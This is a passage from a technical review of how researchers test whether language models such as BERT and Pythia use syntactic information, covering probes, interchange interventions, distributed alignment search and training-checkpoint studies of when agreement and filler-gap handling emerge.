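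With 40% dropout, depth probes had large effects on the original BERT, where ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. The question-answering model's answers also followed the imposed tree in three sets of ambiguous questions, and any amount of dropout gave larger effects than none. Longer probe training explains part of the difference from the 2021 results, since even distance probes without dropout had a small effect.

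Dropout made the probes worse at decoding syntax trees but better for interventions. Choosing a probe by its accuracy can therefore yield a probe that is poorly suited to testing whether the model uses syntactic information.

The larger effects from dropout probes are not necessarily more trustworthy, because these probes change more of the state and may alter other information along with the syntax. In a further experiment that partly addresses this concern, Tucker and colleagues wrote 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where only the verb shows which noun the clause describes. Imposing the correct tree improved the model's answers, which general damage to the state would be unlikely to do.

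In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, no probe intervention changed the answer probabilities on ambiguous sentences by more than 1%. One of the models scored 99% on a separate test designed to catch shortcuts, and imposing the correct tree did not significantly change that score either. These models may not use the syntax in question, or they may store it in a form that dropout probes miss.

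### Swapping one direction between two sentences

AlterRep sets the new value of a property by a formula, and Tucker and colleagues found it by gradient descent. An interchange intervention instead takes the value from a real sentence. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, copies part of the source's internal state into the base run, and checks whether the output changes to match the source.

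In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied this idea to single neurons in GPT-2. They left the prompt unchanged, set one neuron to the value it takes when the subject has the opposite number, and measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. The neurons that affected this ratio suggested two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent.

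A property may be spread over many neurons, however. In that case, the swap can follow a direction *a* of length 1 through the whole hidden state:

*h*′ = *h*(base) + *a* *a*ᵀ(*h*(source) − *h*(base))

The term *a*ᵀ(*h*(source) − *h*(base)) is a single number, the difference between the two states along *a*. Multiplying *a* by this number and adding the result to the base state gives it the source's value along *a* and leaves everything at right angles to *a* unchanged.

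Suppose the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators". If *a* encodes the subject's number and the model uses that information, the swap should raise the probability of "are" relative to "is". The second noun is the same in both sentences, so the model cannot produce this change by copying that noun's number.

The direction *a* can come from a probe, or from the difference between the average singular and plural states. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the model's output. DAS starts with a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts *a* by gradient descent to minimise

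−Σ log *p*′(source's verb)

where *p*′ is the probability after the swap. The model's own weights stay fixed. A probe's training rewards separating the labels, whereas DAS rewards changing the output.

### CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing *a* on 29 grammatical tasks, using nine finished Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task had 400 training examples and 100 test examples. For the author example, the effect of a swap is

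log [*p*(is) / *p*(are)] + log [*p*′(are) / *p*′(is)]

which is zero if the odds between the two verbs do not change. The team took the most effective word position in each layer and averaged over layers.

They also adapted the control tasks used for probes. In the control version, the swap has to change the output between two unrelated words, "dog" and "give", instead of the two grammatical continuations. There is no grammatical reason to link one of these words with singular subjects and the other with plural subjects. They subtracted the control effect from the real one before choosing the best positions. The table shows the averages for Pythia-1B, including a swap of the entire hidden state for comparison.

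| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Two-cluster grouping | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole state | 4.23 | 4.29 |

Probe directions have over a hundred times the effect of random directions and about 87% of the effect of replacing the whole state. So on these tasks, the finished model uses most of the directions that separate the labels. The probe's figure rises after subtraction because, in at least some layers, its swap moved "dog" and "give" the opposite way from their assigned labels.

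The result is less specific to syntax than it may look. The sentences in each pair usually differ by one word, and the best position for the swap can be that word. A swap there may do little more than replace "author" with "authors". It shows that the model uses the difference between the words, but not that the model carries that difference to the verb as grammatical number.

How a probe is fitted also affects how well its direction works for changing a property. A direction that is good for reading a property is not always good for changing it. In Pythia-70M, penalising large weights raised the effect of probe directions from 1.72 to 2.70, which agrees with the earlier finding about ridge regression in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Directions from linear discriminant analysis, which also learns from labels, barely beat random directions.

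DAS had by far the largest raw effect, but it lost more than two thirds of it after subtraction. Much of its advantage seems to come from being able to connect almost any input difference to almost any output difference. After subtraction, DAS still led slightly in the three smallest models. The probe led in every model with at least 160 million parameters, although Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes at these sizes.

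The comparison with whole-state swaps also raises doubts. If DAS only isolated information that the model normally uses, one would not expect it to have more than twice the effect of copying everything. Results for individual tasks show where the excess arises:

| Model | Task | DAS | Probe | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 5.81 | 4.78 | 4.91 |
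| Pythia-1B | Agreement across "that hated the manager" | 6.62 | 5.23 | 5.51 |
| Pythia-1B | Agreement across "that the customers hated" | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Pythia-1B | Presence of a comma after "While the students dressed" | 22.09 | 2.08 | 3.20 |
| Pythia-14M | "Ever" or "never" after "No consultant" or "The consultant" | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For agreement, the three kinds of swap give similar effects, so the evidence that Pythia-1B uses the encoded difference doesn't depend on DAS. The last row is the most troubling because DAS found a direction with a large effect (1.13 after subtracting the control), even though copying the whole state hardly affected Pythia-14M's choice between "ever" and "never". The model chose correctly only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

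### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping a direction in the model's state may change the output as though a property had changed, by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use for that property. The direction can combine this pathway with information that is present in the state but disconnected from the output.

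In the two-dimensional example at an angle of 0°, *y* encodes number but does not affect the verb, while *x* affects the verb but is always −0.4. If the direction *a* points halfway between the two axes, swapping along it from a plural source into a singular base turns (−0.4, −1) into (0.6, 0). The score for "are" rises from −0.4 to 0.6, and the model outputs "are".

The output now follows the source's number, although without the intervention the model would choose "is" for both sentences. The difference in *y* has changed *x*, which never varies in ordinary text. DAS would choose exactly this direction, because no other direction changes the verb's score more. For any angle *t* from 0° to 90° between the readout's direction and the *x*-axis, the best direction changes the score by 1 + sin *t*, whereas a swap along *y*, or of the whole state, changes it by 2 sin *t*:

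| Angle *t* | Swap along *y* or of the whole state | Swap along the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| 30° | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The error is largest when the model does not use the property at all. This is a particular risk at early checkpoints. Arora and colleagues found that DAS has an effect even in a newly initialised Pythia-1B.

Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace swap can show that the model normally uses the chosen direction only if there is further evidence.

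Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to how Makelov et al. define an illusion. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov et al. would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their interventions, but they credit the criticism with having advanced the field.

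The two sides disagree mainly about how to recognise an illusion and how often one occurs in real models. The example above proves only that a swap can mislead. The "ever" result suggests that something similar happens in at least some real cases, since the whole-state swap had almost no effect there. Comparing against a whole-state swap is easy to add to any DAS experiment and does not depend on the disputed definition. The comparison isn't decisive, because a whole-state swap also copies information that could work against the property.

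A learned direction can also be tested on new kinds of sentence. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) did this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, using constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing follows the verb, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". They learned DAS directions in Pythia-1.4B from some of seven such constructions and tested them on the others, including sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

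The directions transferred well between constructions. At every word position tested, their effects were significantly larger in sentences with a single clause between the displaced phrase and its usual place than in either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other required the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the answer depended on whether the verb takes an object, so a general push towards ending the sentence cannot explain the transfer.

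Transfer makes it less likely that DAS merely exploited quirks of its training sentences, but it does not rule out a dormant pathway. In the two-dimensional example, the misleading direction would work on every construction that encodes number along *y*, even though the model did not use number in any of them.

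## When in training do models begin to rely on syntax?

Most of the interventions described so far tested finished models. Running them on earlier checkpoints should show when a model began to use syntactic information. Arora and colleagues did this for two constructions in Pythia-1B. They swapped activations along directions found by linear probes and by distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction along which a swap best changes the output.

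### "Any" and missing objects in Pythia-1B

The first construction tests the choice between "any" and "some". "Any" is a negative polarity item, a word that usually needs a negation elsewhere in the sentence, and linguists say that the negation licenses it. The test uses pairs like this:

- "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any"
- "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which needs "some"

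The second construction is the filler-gap dependency, the link between a displaced phrase such as "who" (the filler) and the empty place where it would normally stand (the gap). In the test, the gap is a long way from the filler:

- "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which needs a word such as "him"
- "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which is complete and needs a full stop

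Arora and colleagues repeated the swap at each layer and word position for a series of checkpoints. The table shows the positions where the swap began to have an effect.

| Step | "Any" or "some" | Filler-gap dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The first word ("No" or "The") and the main verb "landed" | |
| 2,000 | "has", in the middle layers | "that" or "who", the "the" after it, and the last word |
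| 3,000 | "that" | |
| After 10,000 | | The main verb |

In both cases, the model at first moves information almost directly from the word that differs to the place where it predicts the next word. Later it passes the information through intermediate words. In the finished model, the negation has its effect at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in late layers. Most of these dates therefore mark changes in the route the information takes. The first date in each column is the best candidate for when the model begins to use the information.

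Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms emerge in discrete stages rather than gradually. But Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this point in training, so a change that took several hundred steps would look just as abrupt as an instantaneous one.

A model could also pass the tests with less syntax than the constructions require. "The athlete that loved no ministers has landed" can't continue with "any", because the negation is inside the relative clause. But the test pairs differ only in the first word, so a model could choose correctly by checking whether "no" occurs anywhere in the sentence.

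### Effects before any training

DAS had an effect at every checkpoint, including the untrained model, which can't be using grammar. Even random layers produce different hidden states for the two sentences and pass changes in those states on to the output, so DAS can link the difference in hidden states to the output, as it does with a dormant pathway.

A simplified calculation shows how large this artificial effect can be. Let *d* be the difference between the two sentences' hidden states at one position. Let *g* be the gradient of the score that the swap is meant to raise, for example the score of "any" minus the score of "some". If the later layers respond linearly, swapping along a direction *a* of length 1 changes the score by

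(*a* · *d*)(*a* · *g*)

Swapping the whole state changes it by *d* · *g*, which equals |*d*| |*g*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between *d* and *g*. The best choice for DAS is the direction halfway between them, which gives

|*d*| |*g*| (1 + cos θ) / 2

In an untrained model, *d* and *g* are unrelated, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Cos θ is therefore close to zero, so swapping the whole state has almost no effect, while DAS still achieves half of |*d*| |*g*|.

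Subtracting the untrained model's value from every later one doesn't solve the problem, because |*d*| and |*g*| can grow during training. The invented example below uses the DAS effect on two arbitrary output words as the control. The gradient for this control has the same length as *g* but stays perpendicular to *d*.

| Checkpoint | Length of *d* × length of *g* | cos θ | Whole state | DAS | Control | DAS minus control |
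|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The raw DAS curve rises fastest between A and B, although the model doesn't use the difference at either checkpoint. An intervention curve therefore needs a baseline as much as a probe curve does, and researchers have to measure that baseline again at each checkpoint.

Comparing fully trained models of different sizes suggests that the artificial part does grow. In CausalGym, the average DAS effect rises from 3.94 in Pythia-14M to 10.74 in Pythia-1B. With the "dog" and "give" control subtracted, it rises only from 1.84 to 3.34, so the control accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points of growth.

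For the two constructions that Arora and colleagues followed through training, the two smallest models make a useful comparison, because the smaller one performs close to the chance level of 50%:

| Construction and model | Accuracy | Whole state | Probe | DAS | DAS minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any", Pythia-14M | 56% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 5.62 | 2.15 |
| "Any", Pythia-31M | 84% | 2.09 | 2.04 | 5.16 | 0.66 |
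| Filler-gap, Pythia-14M | 49% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 0.44 |
| Filler-gap, Pythia-31M | 67% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4.16 | 1.83 |

For "any", the effects of the probe direction and the whole state both triple as accuracy improves, while the DAS effect falls slightly. Subtracting the control makes the mismatch worse. If these were two checkpoints of one model, DAS would suggest that the model relied on the negation more when it could barely do the task than after it had improved.

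The stages in Pythia-1B have better support than DAS alone could provide, because the positions with the most effect in each layer were largely the same for probe directions and DAS. But the published plots show raw effects without the control, so they are better evidence of the route information takes than of the training step at which the model starts to use it.

### A model trained on a child's share of text

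Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a model can learn filler-gap dependencies from about as much language as a child encounters. They used a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, trained on the BabyLM corpus. The corpus contains about 100 million words of children's books, conversation, subtitles and similar material, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They ran DAS on 19 checkpoints from 1 million to 100 million words of training, at all 12 layers and six word positions, with at least six random seeds.

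They compared questions such as "What did the student read?", which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. Topicalisation moves the object to the front, as in "The student, the teacher liked". For both constructions, a successful swap makes the model predict the end of the sentence instead of an object such as "him".

The largest effect for questions in any layer was about 0.8 after 1 million words, 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. It passed 8, the level Desai and Nair call strong, after around 50 million words. They note that children are sensitive to these dependencies by about 18 months and that 10 million words corresponds to the ages of two to five, so the model needs far more text than a child does.

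They also tested whether a direction learned from one construction works on the other. At 100 million words, the effects were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer was weaker than the effect within a construction, but still substantial. It was better from the rare construction to the common one than the reverse, contrary to what Desai and Nair had expected. Transfer was also stronger when both sets of sentences had animate fillers, such as "who", or both had inanimate ones, such as "what". They conclude that the model learns a partly shared representation that remains tied to particular constructions and words.

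Desai and Nair report neither an arbitrary-label control nor a test on the untrained model. The effect of 0.8 at 1 million words partly makes up for this, since it shows that DAS had little effect on a model at an early stage of learning. It doesn't show how much of the later rise is artificial, because the control effect may have grown too. By contrast, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a control with random labels and another with out-of-distribution labels.

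The missing control also affects how to interpret the effect sizes. Desai and Nair call effects of 3 to 6 moderate, citing Pythia-14M as an example, and effects above 8 strong, citing Pythia-6.9B. The raw averages for these two models in CausalGym are 3.94 and 9.95. Subtracting the control lowers them to 1.84 and 2.48, which removes about nine tenths of the difference between the "moderate" and "strong" models.

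Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could also explain the result. The right continuation after a gap is a question mark or a full stop, so DAS may have found a direction that only makes the model end the sentence. Transfer between the two constructions doesn't rule this out, because both end in punctuation. A control with the same choice of endings but no filler, like the one Boguraev and colleagues used for Pythia-1.4B, would help rule it out.

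The two filler-gap studies report effects after very different amounts of training. In Pythia-1B, the effect became visible at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, while the BabyLM model showed large effects after tens of millions of words. Pythia's test is harder because its gap follows a distant preposition rather than the verb. The models also differ in size, training text and perhaps the number of weight updates per word. The onset measured in one model on one construction is therefore a poor guide to the onset in other models or on other constructions.

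### Swapping the attractor

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied subject-verb agreement by intervening on Pythia at several checkpoints. In prompts such as "The key near the cabinets", they replaced the hidden state at the attractor, "cabinets", with the state from a matched control prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct verb.

The effect was small and positive at every checkpoint tested. It was 0.020 (confidence interval 0.018 to 0.023) at step 256 and 0.022 (0.017 to 0.028) at the end of training.

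This looks as if nothing happened to agreement during training, but the test could miss the most important change. Let *n* be the subject's number and *m* the attractor's, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let the score for "are" minus the score for "is" be

*s* *n* + *c* *m*

With a plural subject and a singular attractor, the score is *s* − *c*. Making the attractor plural raises it to *s* + *c*, a change of 2*c*, whatever the value of *s*. If *c* is 0.01, the test gives 0.02 both for a model that ignores the subject (*s* = 0) and for one that depends on it heavily (*s* = 3).

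The test therefore measures how much the attractor misleads the model, which is very little throughout training. This may be because the model had not yet learned to match verbs to any noun at step 256, and had learned to ignore the attractor by the end. Finding out when the model starts to use the subject's number would require changing the number encoded for the subject.

In "The key near the cabinets", the attractor is also the last word before the verb. If the control prompt differs only in that noun, replacing the noun's hidden state has exactly the same effect on the prediction as changing the noun in the text, because the states of the earlier words don't depend on the noun. With such prompts, the experiment provides little evidence about where the model stores number information.

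### When an early effect points the wrong way

The main task in the same paper shows that information can affect the output early in training without improving it. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M usually chose the repeated name (here "John") and was correct on 32% of prompts, well below chance.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the hidden state at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a new name there, such as "Alice". This raised the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" from −0.75 to 0.20 at step 2,000, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 in the finished model. The original state therefore affected the output at both checkpoints, but at step 2,000 it made the answer worse. Replacing it with a random vector of the same length gave almost the same results, so the choice of name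 hardly mattered.

At some checkpoint, making the subject plural could raise the probability of "is", the opposite of what agreement requires. This would count as use of syntax if onset is defined as the first large effect, but not if the definition requires the output to change in the direction that grammar predicts.

In the finished Pythia-160M, one attention head lowers the score of the repeated name. This head was almost inactive at step 2,000. To test what the early model lacked, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. The score difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. Copying eight other randomly chosen heads had no such effect, and neither did multiplying the early head's output by up to 16.

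The early checkpoint's hidden states therefore already contained information that the later head could use but the early head did not yet use. A linear probe could find such decodable but unused information, although Dahiya and Blondin did not fit one. Researchers could look for the same situation in subject-verb agreement directly by copying a later head into an earlier checkpoint.

### Sensitivity to grammar and ablation

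Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, followed syntax through training with a measure that needs no trained classifier. For each minimal pair in BLiMP, they averaged the hidden states over the words of each sentence and subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's average from the grammatical one's. Their syntactic sensitivity index for a phenomenon such as agreement is

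average similarity of these differences within the phenomenon − average similarity to those of other phenomena

A high index value means that grammatical errors of one kind shift the hidden states in a consistent and distinctive direction. In small GPT-2 models, the index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens of training and then rose gradually. In contrast, supervised probes for grammaticality scored no higher on fully trained models than on untrained ones.

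The index and BLiMP accuracy tended to approach their final values together. Like probe scores, this correlation doesn't show that the model uses syntactic information. Duan and colleagues therefore also ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the original GPT-2, they ablated about 467 neurons that responded consistently to grammatical errors, 5% of the total. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 631 points on grammatical sentences, while ablating the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. In Pythia-2.8B, the difference was 16,414 points.

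These increases are so large that the models must have lost much more than grammar. A more specific test would measure whether the ablated models still prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Duan and colleagues also ran the ablations only on finished models, so their results can't show when in training models begin to rely on syntax. Ablating the same neurons at earlier checkpoints of another run would not work, since two of their models with different random seeds shared only about 1.5% of the selected neurons.

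They also describe a critical period of rapid specialisation in the first 16 million tokens and say that models with different seeds converge afterwards. But in their statistical test, the index differed more between two seeds after 16 million tokens than before, which is evidence against this convergence.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Another approach is to intervene during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models while encouraging or discouraging one kind of syntactic structure, then compared how well the models handled grammar.

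In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head may link verbs to their objects, for example, and another may link nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measure it using attention weights, which determine how much each word's new state draws on every other word. For each word, they find the other word with which it has the largest attention weight in either direction. For each type of relation, they use the head that most often picks out the correct word. The score is the share of all links in a parsed newspaper corpus that these heads recover.

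In ordinary training, this score jumped within a brief window, during which the prediction loss also fell steeply. BLiMP accuracy began to improve sharply soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues date each change by the point where the curve accelerates most:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f* is the score at step *t* and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This rule marks the start of a rise, whereas the steepest-rise rule marks its middle, so the two can give different dates for the same curve. In all three of their ordinary runs, the attention structure came first and grammatical performance second.

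That order doesn't show that one caused the other. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not significantly better at BLiMP. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser linked. For each pair, γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight from *i* to *j* in any head plus the largest from *j* to *i*. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

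| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model's grammar worse and removed the sharp improvement in BLiMP accuracy. This doesn't seem to be because the model was weaker overall, since the model with promoted structure had an even higher loss but normal grammar scores. However, the gap between the ordinary and suppressed models at 300,000 steps is imprecise, because each has a standard error of 5 points.

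The results from Chen and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. Models with suppressed syntactic attention still scored above chance (50%) on BLiMP, so they had some grammar, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Raising syntactic attention above its usual level also brought no clear gain in grammar and made word prediction much worse.

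The penalty may also have removed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. These models first improved at predicting words from long stretches of context and only later from short ones. Their poor grammar could therefore come partly from a lack of local context. Penalising attention to equally close but unlinked words would separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may affect something closely related to the structure, but they point out that grammatical performance consistently improved after the structure appeared, even when they changed its timing.

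Under suppression, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, which suggests that the models had found another way to predict words. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before this drop, made the syntactic structure appear sooner and slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. When the penalty lasted much longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the transition at around step 6,000.

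### Needed for learning or used at a checkpoint

Intervening on a checkpoint shows how one set of weights uses syntactic information at that step. Chen and colleagues instead compared models trained under different objectives for up to 300,000 steps. Their result shows what a model fails to learn when training hinders syntactic structure, but by then the two models may also differ in many other ways.

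Suppressing a structure during training and removing it from the finished model can have different effects. A model might need syntactic attention early on to learn good representations of phrases, and later stop using it. Suppression during training would then damage the model's grammar, while removal from the finished model would do little harm. Conversely, a finished model might depend heavily on one attention head, although a model trained without that head would have learned the same function elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also point out that removing a structure from a finished model may cause damage even though the model no longer relies on it, because the structure has become entangled with the rest of the network.

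Temporarily suppressing syntactic attention doesn't show when models begin to use it either. The models trained under the penalty for the first 3,000 steps were as good as ordinary ones by step 300,000. Ordinary models may not yet use syntactic attention in those first steps, or they may use it from the start and the penalised models learned it later. Only an intervention on a checkpoint from those first steps could distinguish these possibilities.

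## How long can syntax be decodable before the output reflects it?

A few studies have measured the accuracy of a probe and of the model's answers at the same checkpoints. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia, the probe's accuracy rises first. In simple sentences, the model's answers reach the same accuracy within about a thousand steps. When a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, the answers are still less accurate than the probe at the end of training.

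### Agreement in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B

He and colleagues fitted probes for the subject's number to the last hidden state, just before the readout. They compared the probes with how often the model scored the correct verb form above the incorrect one. Their simplest test combines 20 nouns, in the singular and the plural, with eight phrases that contain only singular nouns, such as "to the cabinet". They tested each probe only on nouns it had not seen in training, so memorising nouns could not help it.

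The table adds two harder kinds of agreement and one comparison task, choosing between "himself" and "herself". For that task, the probe predicts the pronoun's gender.

| Model and test | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, varied prepositional phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
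| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, varied prepositional phrases | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

At step 512, the probe is right on at least 93% of the agreement prompts, while the output is at or below chance. On the simple prompts in Pythia-6.9B, probes given only the prompt's words, or random numbers instead of hidden states, stayed near chance. The gap therefore doesn't come from the wording of the prompts or from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary data.

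For simple agreement and prepositional phrases, the output has improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint after step 512. The improvement could have come at any point in those 488 steps, which cover about one billion tokens. On the pronoun task, the probe and the output rise together, and by step 2,000 the output is slightly ahead (90% against 85%).

With relative clauses, the gap remains at the end of training. A probe on the fully trained Pythia-6.9B decodes the subject's number perfectly after prefixes like "The author that admires the senators", but the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one only 75% of the time. After "The author that the senators admire", it does so 91% of the time, possibly because the misleading noun "senators" doesn't come directly before the verb. In the first kind of sentence, the correct verb was never the model's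 most likely next word, even when it was more probable than the incorrect form.

The probe may also need less syntactic information than these results suggest. The subject is the first noun in every agreement prompt, so a probe that decodes only the first noun's number would be just as accurate. In "The author that admires the senators", it could also use the verb "admires", which agrees with "author".

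A model that always prefers "is" gets exactly 50% on the simple test. As the two-dimensional example showed, such a preference can hide a real effect of number on the verbs' scores. He and colleagues report accuracy, so their results can't show whether a plural subject already raised the score of "are" at step 512. The gap measures how long it takes for number to change the preferred verb, and the model may start using number earlier than that.

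### Did the hidden state change, or the readout?

The score difference between the two verbs is *h* · *D*, where *D* is *w*(are) − *w*(is), so it can change through the hidden state or the readout. Its change from one checkpoint to the next has three parts:

Δ*h* · *D* + *h* · Δ*D* + Δ*h* · Δ*D*

The first part comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from the two changing together. Suppose only one coordinate matters, and the hidden state's value on it grows from 0.5 to 1 while the readout's weight on it grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The score difference then rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. The hidden state alone contributes 0.1 of this rise, the readout alone 0.2, and the joint change 0.2. We can't recover this split from the scores alone.

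A readout swap isolates the second part by scoring one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout. If the information was already in a usable form at step 512 and only the readout lagged, a later readout should choose the right verbs from the same hidden states. He et al. tried the readouts of all the intermediate checkpoints in their set on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512, and even the best one performed at chance on simple agreement.

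This suggests that the hidden states also had to change before agreement could appear in the output. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the measure was again accuracy. A later readout might have responded to number in the right direction while still favouring "is" for every prompt.

In a separate test, the final readout did help at a later stage. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout gave the right verb for 80.0% of the simple prompts, while the final readout gave it for 92.5% using the same hidden states.

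However, such a gain can be misleading. If all the hidden states and readout rows rotated together during training, the model's predictions would stay the same, but a swap would pair states in one orientation with rows in another. To check whether orientation mattered, He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below that of the model's own readout. Matching only the overall scale or the lengths of the rows had almost no effect.

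The gain from 80.0% to 92.5% therefore depends on the final readout's orientation, and is weak evidence that the readout had been limiting the model's performance. The rotation is also an imperfect check, because it is fitted to the whole vocabulary and can match most words well while moving "is" and "are" away from the direction that separates singular from plural.

Swapping in readouts from later checkpoints gives clearer evidence that the readout lags in general word prediction, but mostly outside English. Over Wikipedia text in nine languages, only 2.3% of it English, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's step-256 states by 1.50 nats. For English, the best later readout lowered the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and from step 1,000 onwards no other readout clearly helped. The readout therefore seems to lag only slightly behind the hidden states in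 English, the language of the agreement tests.

He and colleagues also removed eight directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000 and left the model's own readout in place. Agreement accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the states' length. They had chosen the directions that contribute most to the score difference between the right and wrong verbs in the final readout, so removing them would block almost any information, syntactic or not, from affecting the choice. The result shows which directions the model uses to choose its verb at that step, but not what information determines the choice.

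### Training a faster readout

In three Pythia models, the readout rows reorganise most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is also when simple agreement appears in the output. To test whether how fast the readout learns affects the gap between probe and output, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Three of these models started from the same weights, were trained on the same text in the same order, and differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual rate, the usual rate, or four times the usual rate.

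The early gap was smaller in models whose readout learned faster. It had closed by step 1,024 in the models with the usual and fast readouts, and by step 2,048 in the model with the slow readout. Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave results consistent with this. In the slow-readout model, using the step-512 readout on step-256 states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after the rotation check. In the fast-readout model, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

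This is the best evidence that the readout can delay the output, because the experiment changed the readout's speed directly. But the property studied was the frequency class of the next word (for example, whether it is common or rare), not syntax. A readout could learn to favour common words quickly and still take much longer to separate "is" from "are".

The experiment also had only one training run per learning rate, and changing the readout's learning rate also changed the hidden states. The readout makes up about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so a gap between probe and output can depend on a training setting that hardly affects the final loss.

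### Two onsets for Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues estimate that agreement in Pythia-410M becomes decodable at step 297 and that correct behaviour begins at step 1,414. The lag is about 1,100 steps, or 2.3 billion tokens.

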